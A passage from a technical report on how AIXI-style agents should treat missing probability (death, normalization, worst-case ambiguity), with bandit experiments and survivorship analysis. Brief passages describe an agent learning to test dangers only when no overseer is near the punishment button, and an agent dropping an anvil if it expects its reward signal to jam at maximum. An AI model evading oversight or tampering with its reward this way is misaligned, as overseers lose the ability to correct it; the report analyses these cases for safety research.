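Sterkenburg is less satisfied. If a limit computable predictor is acceptable, he asks, why not average all limit computable probability measures, which leaves no missing probability to share? Sterkenburg's own chapter contains a partial answer. The normalized mixture is limit computable, but by Putnam's diagonal argument the average is not. Still, limit computability is a weak property. Anyone who uses such a predictor has to decide when to stop refining an estimate and act on it. If a program makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable and can no longer learn every computable sequence.

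In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that two defenses of Solomonoff's predictor conflict. The predictor depends on the programming language used to measure program length, but its defenders reply that predictors based on different languages converge as data accumulates. They also answer the objection that none of these predictors is computable by pointing out that computable approximations exist. However, a computable approximation that is a proper probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different sequences. They are then not guaranteed ever to agree, and more data may even increase their disagreement.

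Normalizing neither creates nor removes this dilemma, though Neth thinks it makes the appeal to approximation somewhat harder to defend. It also biases any real system toward fast programs. At a deadline, the system can't tell a slow program from one that has stopped, so it shares out the slow program's probability among the faster ones too.

### Whether anything forces the choice

Neth gives the standard Bayesian argument for normalizing. Suppose an agent treats its probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 as fair prices for two tickets, one paying 1 if the next bit is 0 and the other paying 1 if it is 1. The agent would sell both tickets for a total of 0.8. Whichever bit arrives, it must pay out 1 on one of them, so it loses 0.2. Bayesians call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

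The agent is certain to lose money only if another bit is certain to arrive. If the sequence ends instead, neither ticket pays and the agent keeps the 0.8. The argument therefore works only for someone who has already rejected the first view, which Neth mentions as an alternative to normalizing.

The Bayesian case also doesn't single out Solomonoff's formula. Neth also cites a theorem that any forecast that breaks the rules of probability is less accurate, whatever happens, than some forecast that obeys them. If accuracy is measured by the sum of squared errors over both bits, the forecast of 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.20 if the next bit is 0 and 1.00 if it is 1. Splitting the missing probability equally gives 0.7 and 0.3, which lowers both errors, to 0.18 and 0.98. Solomonoff's formula splits it in proportion to the original predictions, giving 0.75 and 0.25. This lowers the first error to 0.125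 but raises the second to 1.125, so it isn't a guaranteed improvement.

Lattimore and colleagues agree that the normalization is not unique but call it "philosophically and technically the most attractive". Its main attraction is that it preserves the ratios between predictions. Solomonoff's formula is the only one that does this at every step while making the next-symbol probabilities add up to one. Keeping the ratios makes sense if the programs that stopped would have predicted much the same as the ones that didn't. That condition fails in the example with hypotheses A and B, where all of the missing quarter belongs to B. B only ever predicts a 1, but stepwise normalization still gives two thirds of the missing quarter to 0.

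Campbell, in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, argues against normalizing at all. Campbell imagines a black box that falls to Earth and stamps zeros and ones onto a tape. The box might stamp a 0 next, stamp a 1, or stop forever, and the universal mixture already assigns a probability to each outcome. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to the sequence 010, 0.3 to 0100, and 0.1 to 0101. Then, after 010, the probability of a 0 is one half, that of a 1 is one sixth, and that of stopping is one third. Normalization changes these to three quarters, one quarter and zero.

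Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes a source that never stops, so it guarantees nothing about the normalized predictor if the box can stop. The unnormalized mixture includes sources that stop, and it gives their endings at least a constant fraction of the correct probability. Campbell accepts a predictor with only two outcomes when someone knows in advance that the box will keep stamping, for instance because a trustworthy person has looked inside. Normalizing without that knowledge assigns probability zero to an ending that may occur, and the predictor can't correct this mistake afterward because it receives no observations after an ending.

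## Third view: the missing probability is ignorance, valued at its worst case

The first view treats the missing probability as the chance of an ending, and the second redistributes it among the remaining predictions. Wyeth and Hutter propose leaving it unassigned, because a program that stops has made no prediction about what comes next. With the earlier probabilities of 0.6 for a 0 and 0.2 for a 1, the probability of a 0 could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, and nothing in the model favors one value over another.

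Sets like this belong to the theory of imprecise probability. As *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) recounts, the philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the name "credal set" for a closed, convex set of distributions that represents a belief. (A convex set includes every weighted average of its members.) For a semimeasure ν, the credal set is the core, which contains every probability measure p with

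p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A.

A member of the core can add to the probabilities that ν assigns but can't reduce them. Informally, it distributes the semimeasure loss at each history x among the infinite continuations of x. In the earlier example where half the probability disappears before the first symbol, the core contains every mixture of half fair coin flips and half any probability distribution. Later losses leave less freedom, since probability lost after "01" has to go to sequences that begin with "01".

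### An expectation for incomplete probabilities

An agent with a credal set still needs one number per action. The Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s, supplies one. For a quantity f that is never negative, it is

∮ f dν = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

For each level b, we take the probability that f reaches at least b, and then add up these probabilities over all levels. With an ordinary probability measure, this gives the ordinary expectation. (If f can be negative, a second integral adds ν(f ≥ b) − 1 over the negative levels.)

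Suppose the agent receives 10 if the next bit is 0 and 4 if it is 1, with the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 from above. The agent receives at least 4 either way, so the first 4 counts in full. It receives the other 6 only if the bit is 0, which adds 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. The total is 7.6, the same as the ordinary expectation when all of the missing 0.2 is assigned to bit 1. Counting the missing probability as zero reward gives 6.8, and stepwise normalization gives 8.5.

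The integral always equals the lowest expectation over the core. At every level b, each p in the core gives the event f ≥ b at least as much probability as ν does, so no member's expectation can be below the integral. The member that sends the loss at each history to the continuation with the lowest f has an expectation equal to the integral. (If no continuation has the lowest f, members of the core come as close as we like.) Wyeth and Hutter take the general theorem from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. An agent that maximizes the Choquet integral therefore follows a maximin rule, picking the action whose worst expected value is highest.

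Such an agent has no single probability for a 0. If we swap the rewards, so that a 0 gives 4 and a 1 gives 10, the missing 0.2 goes to the bit 0 and the value is 5.2. Two agents with the same model but different goals therefore plan using different distributions.

This also blocks the Dutch book from the previous section, in which an agent loses money by selling one ticket on each bit for a total of 0.8. The pessimistic agent would pay at most 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 on a 0, but would charge at least 0.8 to sell one. For a ticket on a 1, the prices are 0.2 and 0.4. It would therefore charge at least 1.2 for the pair, which covers the payout of 1. But there is a range of prices at which it neither buys nor sells each ticket. The width of that range can measure ignorance. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) describes one such measure in current machine learning, which compares upper and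 lower Choquet expectations.

### Where pessimism and death give the same value

Wyeth and Hutter prove in their Theorem 11 that if the possible rewards form a finite set of nonnegative numbers that includes 0, the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the recursive value function. The worst continuation of any history is then a reward of 0 forever, so a pessimistic agent values the missing probability at only the rewards received so far, which is also its value under the recursive function. The first and third views interpret the missing probability differently, but under these conditions they lead to the same actions.

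With other rewards, the agreement ends. Let r_min be the lowest possible reward, L(x) the semimeasure loss at history x under the agent's policy, and Γ(x) the discount weight still to come after x. Then

pessimistic value = recursive value + r_min × Σₓ L(x) Γ(x).

If r_min is negative, the pessimistic view treats missing probability as worse than death. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and the remaining discount weight is 10. Continuing as before would bring a reward of −0.5 at every step, for a total of −5, while another action has all its probability missing. The recursive value of that action is 0, so a recursive agent takes it. Its pessimistic value is −10, so a pessimistic agent continues as before. When every possible reward is positive, as in the perilous environment, where the rewards are 1 and 2, the pessimistic view ranks missing probability above death because even the worst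 continuation brings a positive reward.

The pessimistic agent's choices, unlike the recursive agent's, don't depend on where zero is on the reward scale. Adding a constant to every reward, including those in the worst continuation, changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

Pessimism is a special case of the extended utilities that Wyeth and Hutter allow under the first view. A designer who gives each finished history the utility of its worst infinite continuation gets exactly the Choquet integral. Extended utilities also allow preferences that no Choquet integral of this kind can reproduce, such as rating an ending above every possible continuation.

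### Approximating the pessimistic value from below

Theorem 16 shows that the third view has an advantage in computability. Suppose the utility of infinite histories is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate it from below. If the probabilities that result from the agent's policy and environment are also lower semicomputable, then so is the pessimistic value. Under the same assumptions about utility, if the environment's probabilities are lower semicomputable, so is the value of the best policy.

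A one-step case shows why. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a program that is still computing the model's predictions has so far found a probability of 0.6 for a reward of 1. The pessimistic estimate assigns −1 to the other 0.4, which gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the program then finds another 0.1 of probability, with a reward of 0, the estimate rises to 0.3. If the reward is −1, the estimate stays at 0.2, because the agent had already assumed the worst. New information never lowers it. (Adding 1 to every reward makes them nonnegative, as the theorem requires.)

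Under the death reading, the first estimate is 0.6, since the unassigned 0.4 counts as zero. If the program then finds 0.1 of probability with a reward of −1, the estimate falls to 0.5. Because negative rewards can lower the estimate in this way, the recursive value is no longer lower semicomputable when they are allowed. If all rewards are zero or negative, a program can approximate the value from above but typically not from below.

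Wyeth and Hutter note that the stronger property doesn't directly improve Leike and Hutter's near-optimal version of AIXI, which needs only a limit computable value. They say it can help prove that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, converges to the ideal agent, though this depends on the strength of AIXItl's proof system.

### Reasons to assume the worst

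A set of distributions doesn't include a rule for choosing among them. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their reading "does not inherently justify pessimism" and suggest that one might look for a philosophically justified normalization instead.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance. An ambiguity-averse agent decides as if the probabilities were unfavorable when it can't assign sharp ones. A risk-avoidant agent gives worse outcomes extra attention even when it knows their probabilities. The Choquet agent is ambiguity-averse but not risk-avoidant. It is indifferent between a certain reward of 1 and a known one-half chance of 2, and is cautious only about probability that the model leaves unassigned.

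*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* notes that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms on preferences. This is less independent support than it may seem, because one axiom in Gilboa and Schmeidler's well-known version is already a form of ambiguity aversion. It requires that an agent never dislike hedging between two equally good options.

Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to be pessimistic but has suggested a technical one. If a short program can generate a history, a slightly longer program can print the same history and then continue in the worst possible way for the agent, provided that the worst continuation is computable and doesn't depend on the agent's actions. The universal mixture gives this program substantial weight because it is short. AIXI would then be somewhat pessimistic about simple histories even without a pessimistic valuation rule.

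But a program that continues in the best possible way can be just as short, so the same reasoning supports optimism. Together, the two programs push the agent toward the economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule, which *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes as a weighted average of an option's worst-case and best-case utility. In the example from the opening section, action A had a one-half chance of a reward of 2 and a gap of one half, and action B gave a certain reward of 1.2. If rewards range from 0 to 2, a Hurwicz agent takes A when it puts less than 0.8 of the weight on the worst case.

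Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has shown that the Hurwicz rule reduces to maximin over a different credal set. Suppose the Hurwicz rule selects action a, and μ is the distribution in the original set that is best for a. The new set contains each original distribution mixed with μ, using the Hurwicz weights. The worst-case value of a over the new set equals its old Hurwicz value. Every other action's worst-case value is at most its own old Hurwicz value, because μ is at best as good for that action as the action's own best distribution. Maximin over the new set therefore also selects a. Wyeth instead concludes that a preference for simple programs leads to Hurwicz-like rules and gives maximin no special status.

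Kosoy argues for pessimism mainly because it provides guarantees. This argument is part of infra-Bayesianism, which nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes as a theory of reinforcement learning by Kosoy and Alexander Appel for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. Kosoy argues that this is normal, because the world contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complex, so no hypothesis the agent can compute describes all of it. A usable hypothesis therefore specifies some properties of the world and leaves the rest open. For example, one type of hypothesis in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) recommends a single action in each state, sets a minimum for the expected value of a quantity that includes the reward, and allows any outcome for every other action.

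If the agent can learn a class of such hypotheses, and one of them is true of its world, then as the discount factor approaches one, the agent obtains at least the expected utility that this hypothesis guarantees. Best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee, because the best case only sets an upper limit on how well things could go. In Kosoy's terms, the agent assumes the worst only about what is unknowable, not about everything it doesn't yet know. Kosoy compares this to assuming the worst model of a logical theory, so that the agent makes every provable gain. Planning for an average case would require assuming that the world is both simple and easy to compute, which Kosoy considers false. Infra-Bayesianism assumes only that the world has some simple, easily computed properties that an agent can exploit.

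The guarantee is weak when the true hypothesis leaves almost everything unspecified, because the hypothesis's worst-case value is then low and the agent may do badly without breaking the guarantee. In the related setting of robust bandits, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* points out that matching the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is easier than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight.

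Critics also worry that if the credal set is wide enough to be realistic, every action will look catastrophic. Infra-Bayesians reply that the agent gives its hypotheses ordinary prior weights and applies the worst case only within each one. Suppose it gives 5 percent weight to the hypothesis that a meteor may strike and anything could happen. If every action has the same worst value under that hypothesis, the hypothesis shifts all the totals equally. It affects the choice only if some action can limit the damage. Similarly, if a one-step gap in a semimeasure leaves the same probability missing for every action, then counting the gap as zero, normalizing and assuming the worst all rank the actions in the same order.

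### Keeping to a plan after an observation

A pessimistic agent also has to update its credal set when it learns something. The obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and keep assuming the worst. This can make the agent abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt.

A light will turn red or green. The agent doesn't know whether distribution P or Q is right, and it has no probabilities for them. Red has a probability of 0.8 under P and 0.1 under Q. If the light turns green, the agent gets a reward of 10. If it turns red, the agent chooses between X, which gives a reward of 8 under P and 0 under Q, and Y, which gives 4 under both.

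| Method | X under P | X under Q | X at worst | Y under P | Y under Q | Y at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning before the light | 8.4 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| After red, normalizing each separately | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After red, unnormalized | 6.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After red, unnormalized with offsets | 8.4 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 5.2 |

Before the light changes, the best plan is to take X on red. Under Q, X yields nothing, but red is so unlikely that this hardly matters. After red, separate normalization rescales both distributions to sum to one, which discards the fact that red was eight times as likely under P. Q now carries as much weight as P, so the agent switches to Y.

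Leaving the distributions unnormalized preserves the factor of eight, but by itself it doesn't rescue the plan. X still has the lowest value in its row, because the agent has forgotten that under Q it would almost certainly have received 10 for green. Infra-Bayesianism therefore keeps two numbers with each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the value of a return f as

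λ E_μ[f] + b

where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight and b is an offset. After an observation, λ shrinks in proportion to how likely the observation was under μ, and b grows by the expected return from the branches that did not happen. Here, P ends up with weight 0.8 and offset 0.2 × 10 = 2, and Q with weight 0.1 and offset 0.9 × 10 = 9. These give the last row of the table, so the agent sticks to X.

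The agent then normalizes the set together by subtracting 2 from every value and dividing the result by 0.8. P now has weight 1 and offset 0, while Q has weight 0.125 and offset 8.75. The worst-case values become 8 for X and 4 for Y. The ranking can't change because every value goes through the same shift and scaling.

The drawback is that the agent has to remember what it would have gained in branches it will never see, which depends on its goals and its plans for those branches. A critic could also ask why an agent should keep to a plan it made with less information. Kosoy replies that learning theory measures performance under the starting prior, so an algorithm that aims for performance guarantees should stay consistent with that prior.

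A single semimeasure doesn't require this machinery. Its pessimistic value is also an ordinary expectation over finite and infinite histories. Wyeth and Hutter note that a policy optimal at the start stays optimal, except on histories with probability zero.

### Testing worst-case agents on bandits

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and compared it with classical agents. The test problems are small, with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Most are bandits, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward. The agents' models have no missing probability in the semimeasure sense, so the experiments test pessimism over a set of distributions, not the claim that missing probability represents ignorance.

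As a check, the researchers first gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single probability distribution, so it had no worst case to consider. In four two-armed bandit problems, its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent, and so did its regret, which is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. In a version of Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to the agent's policy, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, although the researchers had given it the full reward structure.

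Another test used two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change at every step, staying between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It had lower worst-case regret than the classical agents, but the researchers had made each classical agent certain of one extreme combination of chances. They note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep pulling the second arm even if the first had paid more for a long time, which makes sense against an adversary but is wasteful otherwise.

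The most informative experiment is a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world can be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm occasionally gives a reward of -1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had no such prior and valued each arm by the worse of the two kinds of world.

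| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action that currently looks best. Other agents used Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis, but their catastrophe rate with the wrong prior was still 64.5 percent.

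In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, without needing one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 steps in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. In such runs, a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100, adding 0.4 to its regret each time.

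On the same figures, pulling the trapped arm in a risky world lowers expected reward by 9.6, so avoiding the better arm is worthwhile on average when more than 4 percent of worlds are risky. A Bayesian agent that had identified the better arm and put the chance of a risky world at just 5 percent would also have avoided it. The large difference when most worlds are risky comes from giving the Bayesian agent a prior of 1 percent when the true share was 99 percent.

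## Does the missing probability track death, and what does a surviving agent learn?

Treating missing probability as a risk of death makes sense if it occurs mainly in situations that would destroy the agent. Otherwise, the agent would avoid harmless situations and could enter deadly ones. Wyeth and Hutter call this interpretation the "mainstream" view but acknowledge that it has problems. Wyeth has argued against it because AIXI's model can lose probability where nothing destructive happens and can predict the destruction of AIXI's hardware without losing any.

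### Gaps without death, and death without gaps

A program that prints a history and then stops has to specify that history, so the universal mixture puts most of its weight on endings that follow histories with short descriptions. Suppose an agent receives the same percept at every step. To stop at step 2^20, a program only needs to contain the number 20, which takes about 9 bits. To stop at a typical step between 2^20 and 2^21, it needs about 20 bits more. Ignoring constant factors, the ending at step 2^20 gets about a million times as much weight, although nothing special happens to the agent at that step.

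Wyeth grants that some endings may coincide with the agent's destruction. Destruction happens only once, so a fairly short program can single it out. But many other histories are just as simple, and Wyeth finds it more natural to see them as places where a model breaks down.

An agent can also die without any probability going missing, because AIXI models itself as separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they exchange actions and observations with the world but are not part of it. If an anvil crushed the robot that runs AIXI, a program in AIXI's model could go on supplying percepts, such as a black camera image and no response from the motors. The probabilities of these percepts would still add up to one.

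Whether AIXI would avoid the anvil then depends on the reward it expects with the black image. If it expects zero reward, the black image is worth exactly as much as missing probability, by the same reasoning as in Theorem 5. If it expects the reward signal to jam at its maximum, it has a reason to drop the anvil.

Martin and colleagues defend their definition as general, since every pattern of death risks matches some semimeasure. AIXI's hypotheses can therefore include one with the right risks, provided that a program can approximate it from below. This doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis gets much weight. Its weight depends on the prior and the agent's experience, and Martin and colleagues' own theorems show that experience never raises the weight of the risky hypothesis relative to a safe counterpart.

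### Why surviving looks like safety

Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if it loses no probability after any history, and risky otherwise. Stepwise normalization turns a risky environment μ into a safe one, μ_norm. The relative probabilities of all percepts are the same in both environments, but the agent can't die in μ_norm.

Theorem 10 concerns the odds that the agent gives μ against its twin. When a percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability it gave that percept. If L is the one-step loss of μ, the twin's probability for the percept is the original one divided by 1 − L. The percept's own probability cancels out, which leaves

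new odds = old odds × (1 − L).

The odds on the risky environment therefore fall whenever the agent survives a dangerous step and stay the same after a safe step. Only a missing percept could raise them, but the agent makes no more updates after that. Martin and colleagues describe this as an observation selection effect, because the agent sees only histories in which it is still alive.

Suppose an agent considers only a risky environment and its twin, and starts with even odds between them. If the risk is 10 percent per step, then after the agent survives twenty steps, the odds of the risky environment are 0.9^20, or about 0.12 to 1. The agent now gives that environment a probability of about 11 percent and puts its risk at the next step at about 1.1 percent, although the true risk is still 10 percent.

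| True risk per step | Odds on the risky environment after 20 survived steps | Agent's estimate of the risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 to 1 | 0.45% |
| 10% | 0.12 to 1 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.000001 to 1 | 0.00005% |

The greater the danger, the faster a survivor becomes convinced that there is none.

The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly. If we start a thousand agents in the safe environment and a thousand in the one with a 10 percent risk of death at each step, all of the first group and about 122 of the second are still running after twenty steps. About 11 percent of the survivors are then in the risky environment, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. But the agents in the risky environment never get evidence that it is dangerous.

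Watching other agents die doesn't help either, because the update between μ and μ_norm depends only on L, not on what the percept shows. For example, μ and μ_norm give the same relative probability to seeing an anvil crush the robot next to the agent. That observation can favor some environments over others, but it can't favor a risky environment over its normalized twin.

### From the odds to the limit

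In a computable safe environment, AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities, which add up to one, so the missing probability in its model goes to zero, as expected (Theorem 9). In a computable risky environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on the path it takes also goes to zero, for any sequence of actions (Theorem 11).

The proof measures how far AIXI's predictions are from the twin's:

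1. Take the squared difference between the two predictions at each step, average it over histories using the true environment's probabilities, and add up the results over all steps.
2. The true environment never gives a history more probability than the twin does, so averaging with the twin's probabilities instead can't make the total smaller.
3. The twin is a computable probability measure, so Solomonoff's convergence bound applies to it. The total is at most ln 2 × K(μ_norm), which is finite.
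4. The differences therefore shrink to zero. The twin's probabilities add up to one, so AIXI's come to do so too.

Martin and colleagues state the result "with μ-probability 1", which makes it sound stronger than it is. Under a constant 10 percent risk of death, the probability of surviving forever is zero, so a statement about the limit describes no actual agent. If an agent has some chance of surviving forever and does survive, the true risk along its path must shrink to zero. The bound in the third step is more informative. Under a constant risk, the twin assigns percepts exactly the probabilities they have for a survivor, so an agent that survives a long time will typically estimate a risk close to zero while the true risk stays at 10 percent.

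These results depend on which hypotheses the agent has. Theorem 10 requires both the true environment and its twin to be among them. If every hypothesis included the same 10 percent risk, surviving would not change the agent's beliefs. AIXI always has the twin when the true environment is computable, because a short extra piece of code does the normalizing. That code makes the twin less probable at the start. If it takes 10 bits, the odds begin at about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the risky environment, and at a 10 percent risk the agent must survive 66 steps before they are even. Theorem 11 also relies on AIXI's complexity-based prior, and Martin and colleagues do not extend it to agents with other priors.

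Learning can therefore bring the beliefs of an agent that never normalizes closer to those of one that does. As the missing probability shrinks along the agent's path, normalizing would change its predictions less and less. The choice between the first two views then matters mostly early in the agent's life and for actions it hasn't tried.

### The cliff

Martin and colleagues illustrate the case of untried actions with a cliff. Action a is always safe and returns the same percept, while action a′ means jumping off the cliff and dying for certain. With positive rewards, an agent that gives enough weight to this environment never jumps. Its history is a string of safe steps, on which the risky environment loses no probability, so the odds between that environment and its twin never move. (After a certain death, normalization would divide zero by zero, so the twin needs some arbitrary rule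 for what follows a jump.)

The agent becomes certain that it will survive on the path it takes, but it may go on believing that a jump would kill it. It would lose this belief only by taking risky actions and surviving them. An agent that considers a moderately dangerous action worth the risk can therefore become more willing to take such actions, since each survival lowers its estimate of the danger.

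An agent's belief about whether an untried action is fatal comes from its prior, which can be wrong. If AIXI's model loses probability after a harmless action, AIXI may avoid that action forever and never learn that it is harmless. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a similar trap for an agent that plans one step at a time and predicts its own later actions. The agent wants to reach another island and swims very well, but it isn't sure it would choose to swim once in the water. It may therefore never jump in, and never learn that it would have swum.

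### Whether AIXI could learn to avoid an anvil

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) makes an older argument, that AIXI can't form the right belief about its own destruction. It considers a robot that runs AIXI and might drop an anvil on its own computer. Solomonoff's method favors the shortest program that reproduces the percepts so far, all of which arrived before the anvil fell. An added instruction to halt makes a program longer without explaining those percepts any better, so AIXI will expect more percepts after the anvil lands. Adding a special symbol for death doesn't help, because AIXI has never seen that symbol either.

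Programmers could punish AIXI for approaching dangerous things, much as parents train small children. Bensinger replies that AIXI would then learn to predict what the programmers punish, which may differ from what is deadly. It would also learn that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, which would give it a reason to test the edge of a cliff when nobody was there.

Wyeth points out in *responses to all criticisms of aixi* that the argument about program length overlooks programs that loop forever, which need no halt instruction. AIXI's hypotheses therefore include histories that end. Wyeth adds in a comment on Bensinger's post that the probability of such an ending eventually approaches zero, but that an ending could still be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases. Bensinger was thus wrong about what AIXI can represent, but Theorem 10 is better support than program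 length for the worry that AIXI can't learn about its death from experience.

Another commenter, matheist, suggested that AIXI could still learn caution if several machines ran a computable version of it and each could read the others' percepts. After an anvil hit one machine, the rest would read garbage from it, infer that they worked the same way, and stay away from anvils. But cromulented objected that one machine's destruction is just one more percept to the others and doesn't end their input. Both can be right, because the surviving machines can learn to expect garbage and low rewards without getting evidence that their percepts will end. That expectation may be enough to make them careful.

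A commenter called itaibn0 proposed a single agent that runs on machines in several places. Whenever it loses a machine, it can no longer observe or act there, so it could work out what losing all of them would mean. In reply to a related proposal, Bensinger said that AIXI would treat its computer as a useful tool and take less care with it than with something it recognized as itself. That is a limitation, but an agent can still have good reasons to protect a tool it depends on. In all of these proposals, the agent learns from percepts that continue after the damage, not from the missing probability.

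### Predicting actions and percepts together

AIXI's usual model takes the agent's actions as given and predicts only the percepts. The most direct way to make the agent part of its world is to treat actions and percepts as one sequence and predict all of it with Solomonoff's ordinary mixture. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the result joint AIXI. Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can generate, so it is not guaranteed to learn to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore analyze the worst case, in which the actions can form any sequence.

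They use about the simplest environment possible, in which each action is a 0 or a 1 and the next percept copies it. The actions and percepts together form the sequence of copied bits from the second view, with actions in the odd positions and percepts in the even ones, so the failure that Lattimore and colleagues proved carries over. For some sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts goes to zero. Ordinary AIXI always gives them at least a fixed positive probability, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses.

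The failure in this result comes from missing probability, so it also bears on whether missing probability can be read as a risk of death. Joint AIXI could press buttons and see them echoed forever, and gaps in its total probability of at least some fixed size would keep recurring. If those gaps were a risk of death, the agent would repeatedly face a substantial risk in a world where nothing can hurt it.

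Normalizing fixes this case. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized version's probability for the correct percept converges to one in every deterministic environment their hypotheses cover, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction never ends. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness. They have shown that joint AIXI can fail to learn under certain actions, but they don't know whether it would ever choose those actions.

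Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by using reflective oracles, which let an agent's hypotheses include the agent itself. But the oracle also fills in all the missing probability, so missing probability can no longer represent death. Any prediction that the agent will be destroyed must then be a prediction about what the agent will observe.

Wyeth illustrates how an agent might learn this way with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so it keeps returning to those rooms, planning to behave properly each time. Wyeth and Hutter's variant recalculates at every step what it would have chosen in the past and attributes any difference from the robot's actual actions to the environment. Wyeth expects that if engineers first interfered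 with its computer in small, harmless ways, this agent would conclude that a falling anvil could interfere with its actions permanently, perhaps leaving it with zero reward forever. It would then have a reason to avoid the anvil even if its probabilities always added up to one.

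## Risk and shutdown: the same choice under each treatment

Even an agent that knows exactly how likely an action is to end the interaction needs a rule for weighing that risk against reward. Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment is a simple example of how this weighing differs between treatments of missing probability. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with no risk of ending the interaction. Action 2 either gives a reward of 2 or ends the interaction, each with probability 1/2. The discount weight at step t is 2^−t.

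Wyeth and Hutter calculate only the recursive values and note that the worst-case value of action 2 is higher than its recursive value. The other values below, and everything about changed rewards, are this report's own calculations from the same definitions.

### One environment, several answers

Always taking action 1 is worth 1 under every treatment, because it loses no probability. The treatments disagree about always taking action 2.

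For a recursive agent, action 2 is worth 2/3, as in the earlier calculation. In a single step the two actions are equally good, since half of 2 is 1. Action 2 is worse overall only because it also puts all later rewards at risk.

An iterative agent counts only the rewards in histories that never end. The chance of surviving m steps is 2^−m, and the discounted rewards up to that point add up to less than 2. Their product goes to 0 as m grows, so always taking action 2 is worth 0.

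Stepwise normalization removes the danger from the agent's calculation. After action 2, the agent's model assigns probability one half to a reward of 2 and leaves the other half unassigned. Normalization divides one half by one half, which raises the probability to 1, so the agent expects to receive 2 at every step, for a total of 2.

A worst-case agent assigns the lowest possible reward to the missing probability. If 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, then at step t it expects 2 with probability 2^−t and 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is 1 + 2^−t. The discounted total is 1 + (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4/3, so this agent takes action 2.

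Now suppose a designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, though the model still gives it no probability. The worst case for the missing probability is now 0, so the total falls to 2/3 and the agent switches to action 1. The designer of a worst-case agent therefore has to choose the list of possible rewards as carefully as the probabilities.

In each of these cases, no policy that mixes the two actions does better than always taking the preferred one.

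### Subtracting a constant from every reward

If a designer subtracts a constant c from every reward, action 1 pays 1 − c and action 2 pays 2 − c. This would change no choices if the environment lost no probability, but here it can. Always taking action 1 is now worth 1 − c under every treatment, and the rest looks like this:

| Treatment | Always action 2, original rewards | Always action 2, after subtracting c | Better than always action 1 |
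|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 2/3 | (2 − c)/3 | when c > 1/2 |
| Iterative | 0 | 0 | when c > 1 |
| Stepwise normalization | 2 | 2 − c | always |
| Worst case, rewards 1 or 2 | 4/3 | 4/3 − c | always |
| Worst case, rewards 0, 1 or 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 − c | never |

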